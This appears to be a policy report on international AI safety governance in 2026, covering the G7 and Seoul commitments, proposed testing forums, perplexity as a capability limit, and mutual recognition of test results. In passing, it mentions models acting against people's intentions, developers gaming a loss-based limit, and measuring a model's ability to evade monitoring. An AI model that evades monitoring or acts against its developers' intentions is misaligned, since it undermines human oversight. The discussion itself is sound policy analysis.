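Anthropic now keeps two documents. Its *Voluntary Commitments* describes one as the company's compliance framework for California's law and other regulations, and the other as a voluntary policy that reflects what the company thinks best practice should be. Anthropic connects this work to both the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments. Separating the two documents makes it easier to see which promises a regulator could enforce and which the company could drop.

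### What would have happened anyway?

The Hiroshima questionnaire clearly exists because of the G7. G7 members asked the OECD to develop a way to monitor the code, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024).

It is much harder to show that the questionnaire caused any testing. OpenAI described red-teaming it had finished before the questionnaire opened, and Anthropic pointed to documents it had prepared for other purposes. The most plausible benefit is to less experienced companies. Bogen and colleagues found that filling in the questionnaire can help their staff assign responsibilities and notice gaps. A company that realises nobody is in charge of testing may well appoint someone.

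Seoul probably had more effect on developers, but some frameworks came before it. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first version a few days before the summit. The Seoul deadline could have influenced most of the others. OpenAI published a progress report, *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), on 7 February, just before leaders met in Paris, and probably chose that week because of the summit.

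The EU was also about to regulate these companies. Negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, five months before Seoul, and its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Most of the companies that published a framework in early 2025 would have needed something similar within months to sell in Europe. So Seoul's main effect on them was probably to bring publication forward and give them a shared idea of what a framework should contain.

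The state laws have a similar history. California legislators introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. It would have required developers to write safety protocols, but the governor vetoed it. The companies' voluntary frameworks may have helped the later, lighter law pass, because lawmakers could ask large developers to publish a kind of document many already had. That would be a real effect of the summit, though nobody has shown how much difference it made.

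There is better evidence that laws affect what companies do. Hersey noted that companies emphasised EU legislation when they explained their approach to AI governance, even though they were answering a G7 questionnaire. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Chinese firms had stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some measures, and credited Chinese regulation, including binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents. None of those firms was in the top three overall, so a legal duty doesn't guarantee good safety work. But a company that ignores a legal duty risks a penalty, while Amazon and Mistral have so far missed their pledges to the OECD without penalty.

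## What stronger arrangements have been proposed?

Between June and December 2026, AI executives, a think tank, the Canadian government and the UN secretary-general proposed arrangements stronger than a G7 statement. They disagree about who should control the criteria, and none says clearly what should happen to a model that fails a test. OpenAI has also suggested a common measure, perplexity, which is fairly easy to calculate but misses much of what makes recent models capable. The most practical next step is probably for governments to accept one another's test results while keeping their own thresholds.

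### The forum the companies want

Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports that at the Évian lunch on 17 June, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the leaders for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing" and give impartial analysis of models' abilities and risks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a "U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate closely with other democracies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who also favoured American leadership, told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter".

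Two weeks later Altman gave more detail in the Financial Times. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the United States would now lead the forum, which would include government representatives and independent experts. The forum would make AI available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules".

That offer of access would have appealed to governments that had just lost access to two of Anthropic's models. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had already told reporters that common standards could help countries keep their access to frontier models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). But losing access would hurt the countries and companies that use a model, and Altman named no penalty for a developer whose model fails a test. He wrote that the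 forum could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs" but did not explain how.

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral AI, was wary of American leadership. He told reporters that you become "unassailable" in other countries by "owning the standards and enforcing them", according to POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*. Mistral competes with the companies that would benefit, so Mensch has an interest in saying this. His concern is still reasonable, because a government that led the forum and also controlled exports could write the rules and decide who was following them. The G7 Research Group thought the guest list, which included AI executives from every G7 country, showed that the other members didn't want to depend on the United States.

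### Making the offer enforceable

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) proposed having governments and civil society help write the standards, with governments overseeing the process, and requiring companies to comply.

The best precedent the commentary cites is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Its recommendations aren't legally binding, but the task force can blacklist a country that ignores them, which makes banks elsewhere reluctant to deal with it.

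The other precedent, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, writes rules that national regulators enforce. Central bankers founded it in 1974, although Brookings dates it to the 2008 financial crisis, which led to the committee's third set of rules, Basel III. The correct history makes the precedent less encouraging for quick agreement, because the committee took until 1988 to agree on its first common capital standard.

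Brookings also wanted the standards to cover competition, access to computing power and audits of how companies behave. These are reasonable concerns, but adding them would make agreement harder, and they have little to do with whether a model can hack into a bank. Enforcement would also need national regulators with power over developers. The EU has such a regulator, but in the US, President Trump's June order ruled out using its testing scheme to create mandatory licensing.

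### Canada's technology stability board

In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked with G7 counterparts about an organisation he called a "technology stability board". Karadeglija reported that it would evaluate models before their release. Prime Minister Mark Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018.

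The comparison with the Financial Stability Board is a bit misleading, because national supervisors inspect banks and the board does not. The board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage, and reviews whether its members have kept their promises. An AI board that evaluated unreleased models itself would be much more ambitious, since it would need testers, secure computers and developers' consent.

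A closer copy would still be useful. It could settle the first of the six parts of common criteria by publishing a list of models that need testing. It could leave the tests to national institutes and review whether governments had run the ones they promised.

Getting countries to consent would be the main obstacle. On the day Solomon described the board, the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). A month later, the G7 chair recorded only the option of a high-level coordinating group. On 3 December, Solomon was still asking for something to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

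### A UN framework within a year

UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states on 23 November to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He was speaking at an AI safety summit in Barbados. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

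The next day the UN Secretary-General in effect called for common evaluation criteria. He told the Security Council that countries needed "common methods to evaluate and verify risks" and common baselines for frontier systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

The UN's existing AI bodies aren't well suited to meeting the deadline. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance next meets in May 2027, and its current mandate covers no sessions after that, according to Tanner and colleagues. The UN's 40-member scientific panel could supply evidence, but its co-chairs deliberately make no policy recommendations.

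The UN General Assembly can pass a resolution by a vote, so one reluctant government can't keep a sentence out, as it can in the G7. But the resolution wouldn't bind that government, and if it were the United States, UN testers might never get access to most of the leading models.

The table sets out what each plan says about the main choices.

| Proposal | Who writes the criteria | Who tests | What follows a failed test | Who has to consent |
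|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's forum | Governments, independent experts and others, led by the US | Not stated, though the forum would analyse models | Not stated; rule-breakers could lose access to models | The US, participating countries and, in practice, developers |
| Brookings' version | Companies, governments and civil society | Not stated; audits would cover companies' conduct | Enforcement comparable to that in finance | G7 governments, which would need power over developers |
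| Canada's board | Not stated | The board | Not stated | G7 and perhaps G20 governments, and developers for early access |
| Guterres's framework | UN member states | Independent evaluators, not named | Safeguards suited to the risk, not specified | Member states, and developers for access |

### Perplexity as a common measure

A new body would still need a way to measure models. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers could use it to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

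On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built a wider proposal around it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

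An invented example shows how perplexity works. Two models start with the word "The" and predict the rest of "The minister signed the treaty" one word at a time. The table gives the probability each model assigned to the actual next word.

| Next word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| minister | 12.5% | 25% |
| signed | 25% | 50% |
| the | 50% | 80% |
| treaty | 25% | 62.5% |
| **Perplexity** | **4** | **2** |

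Model A's four probabilities multiply to 1/256. The fourth root of that, used because there are four words, is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, so Model A's perplexity is 4. On average, its predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Model B's probabilities multiply to 1/16, which gives a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki put GPT-3.5's log-perplexity at about 0.99, GPT-4's at about 0.91, and that of a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Small differences in log-perplexity can therefore accompany large differences in what a model can do.

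Perplexity appeals to governments because it avoids several of the problems that gave testers different scores. The tester doesn't have to choose a number of attempts, a set of tools or an AI judge, and extra reasoning time doesn't change the result.

Testers would still have to agree on which text to use and how to divide it. Companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose a third model gave the whole example the same probability as Model A, 1/256, but split it into eight tokens instead of four. Its perplexity would be 2, half of Model A's, although it predicted the sentence no better. Testers could fix this by averaging over characters instead of tokens.

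Agreeing on the text is harder. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Other developers can't use that code. A common test would need text that no developer had trained on, and probably a neutral institute to keep it secret.

Errors would also matter a lot. Cotra and Denain found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. An error of 0.02 equals about eleven months of progress at the earlier rate and about seven weeks at the current one.

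### What Kaplan objected to

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss "an excellent research tool" but thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Perplexity measures only pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and misses the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic's overall capability score is 127 for GPT-4o and 142.5 for o1, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. OpenAI's own chart supports this objection. In *OpenAI Shares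 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they came out almost three years apart.

Kaplan also thinks developers could game the measure with almost no downside, by changing training in a way that worsens the loss without weakening the model.

The last objection is that a limit covering only pretraining would give companies an incentive to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic says it has evidence that flawed environments, the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning, contributed to some recent incidents.

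The first objection is convincing against a limit based on loss alone, but such a limit could still slow development. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that, among models with public weights, capabilities at a fixed perplexity improve about 52% as fast as the capabilities of the best models. If so, a limit could cut the pace of progress roughly in half at most. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if a limit pushed companies to put more work into later training.

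The two companies' positions are also closer than the exchange suggests, because Pachocki had proposed combining loss with other measurements. Kaplan would add a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These additions would make the measure more accurate but bring back the arguments about test conditions that using perplexity avoids.

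OpenAI's plan has the same gaps as the others. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the plan doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. Developers would write the limits, and each would have to consent. They could build on an agreement that leading executives signed with Trump in September, but it was mainly about self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

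Governments might find perplexity more useful for deciding which models to test. Unlike the EU's computing-power threshold, it reflects gains from more efficient training. But it would have to be one of several triggers, or a model like o3 could go untested.

### Accepting one another's tests

Mutual recognition is a more modest option. Each state accepts some or all of the others' test results without adopting identical rules. Suppose AISI runs a model ten times on a cyber range and the model succeeds six times. Two other governments could both use that result without repeating the test, even if one requires extra safeguards after five successes and the other only after seven.

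Aircraft certification works partly like this. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, states recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness if the standards behind them meet an international minimum. The EU and the United States, whose rules are similar but not identical, have had a closer arrangement since 2011. When one side's regulator approves a new airliner, the other relies on much of that work and concentrates on new or sensitive features.

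The arrangement works largely because each regulator is competent enough to check the other's work. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, investigators found that the American regulator had delegated too much of the checking to Boeing. The European regulator then ran its own review and test flights, and cleared the aircraft about two months after the Americans did. A state that couldn't run its own tests would have had to trust the Americans or ground the aircraft indefinitely.

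This condition only partly holds for AI. The UK and the United States have experienced testers, but the EU's AI Office is short of them, and some of the Network's members have never run a model in a joint exercise. Those members would be accepting results they couldn't check.

Both sides also gain from the aviation agreement, because Boeing wants to sell in Europe and Airbus wants to sell in America. A similar agreement on frontier AI would benefit America much more than Europe, because American companies would avoid far more repeat tests.

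Aircraft designs are also fairly stable, and a manufacturer needs approval for significant changes. Developers can update a model within weeks, and its test results can change a lot, as happened with Mythos Preview. An agreement would have to specify when a result expires.

The biggest gap is the lack of an international minimum standard. Aviation had one long before the EU and the United States made their agreement, while the Network has agreed on what testers should record but not on which results are acceptable. Governments could therefore recognise each other's test reports now and wait to recognise verdicts. The UK's partnership with Canada and Anthropic's request to Japan suggest that both governments and developers want something like this.

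### China and the question of legitimacy

Most of these arrangements would start without China, which was part of the attraction for some people at Évian. According to POLITICO, the leaders and executives came together around China as a common rival, and one chief executive said G7 countries and their allies had to win the AI race. Yet one of Altman's models for the forum was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the United States and the Soviet Union both joined at its foundation in 1957. That comparison is attractive because the agency included both rivals, which an AI forum designed to beat China would not do.

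China's absence would weaken agreed limits more than it would weaken testing. Western institutes can already test open Chinese models, and can calculate their perplexity if the developer publishes the version from before reinforcement learning. But they can do this only after release. If Western developers paused at an agreed limit and Chinese developers didn't, the pause would become harder to defend every month.

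China is also building its own institutions. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish its World AI Cooperation Organization, and a Chinese government-backed academy launched an initiative to pool evaluation tools and benchmarks, according to Tanner and colleagues. If the two sides developed separate tests, each would have little reason to trust the other's results.

Carney met President Xi Jinping on 17 November, and the Canadian account says they agreed to strengthen cooperation, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). It gives no mechanism or timetable. A Canadian board closely modelled on the Financial Stability Board would include China, which belongs to the G20, but Solomon has not said whether that is the plan.

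Other countries also have a complaint about legitimacy, because they would live with the results of criteria that a few rich states and companies had written. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, Xinhua reported. In the UN's consultations before its July dialogue, governments were the only group to put building countries' own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A framework that offered poorer countries only a list of tests would probably disappoint them.

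Defenders of a small group usually argue that it can act quickly and has the expertise. This is a good argument for letting experienced institutes write test methods, because a bad method is bad for everyone. It is a much weaker argument for letting a small group set thresholds, which are a political choice. Governments could have the Network write the methods and a wider body, such as the G20 or the UN, discuss thresholds. The wider body would be slow, but it would give countries outside the G7 some say in which dangers they have to live with.
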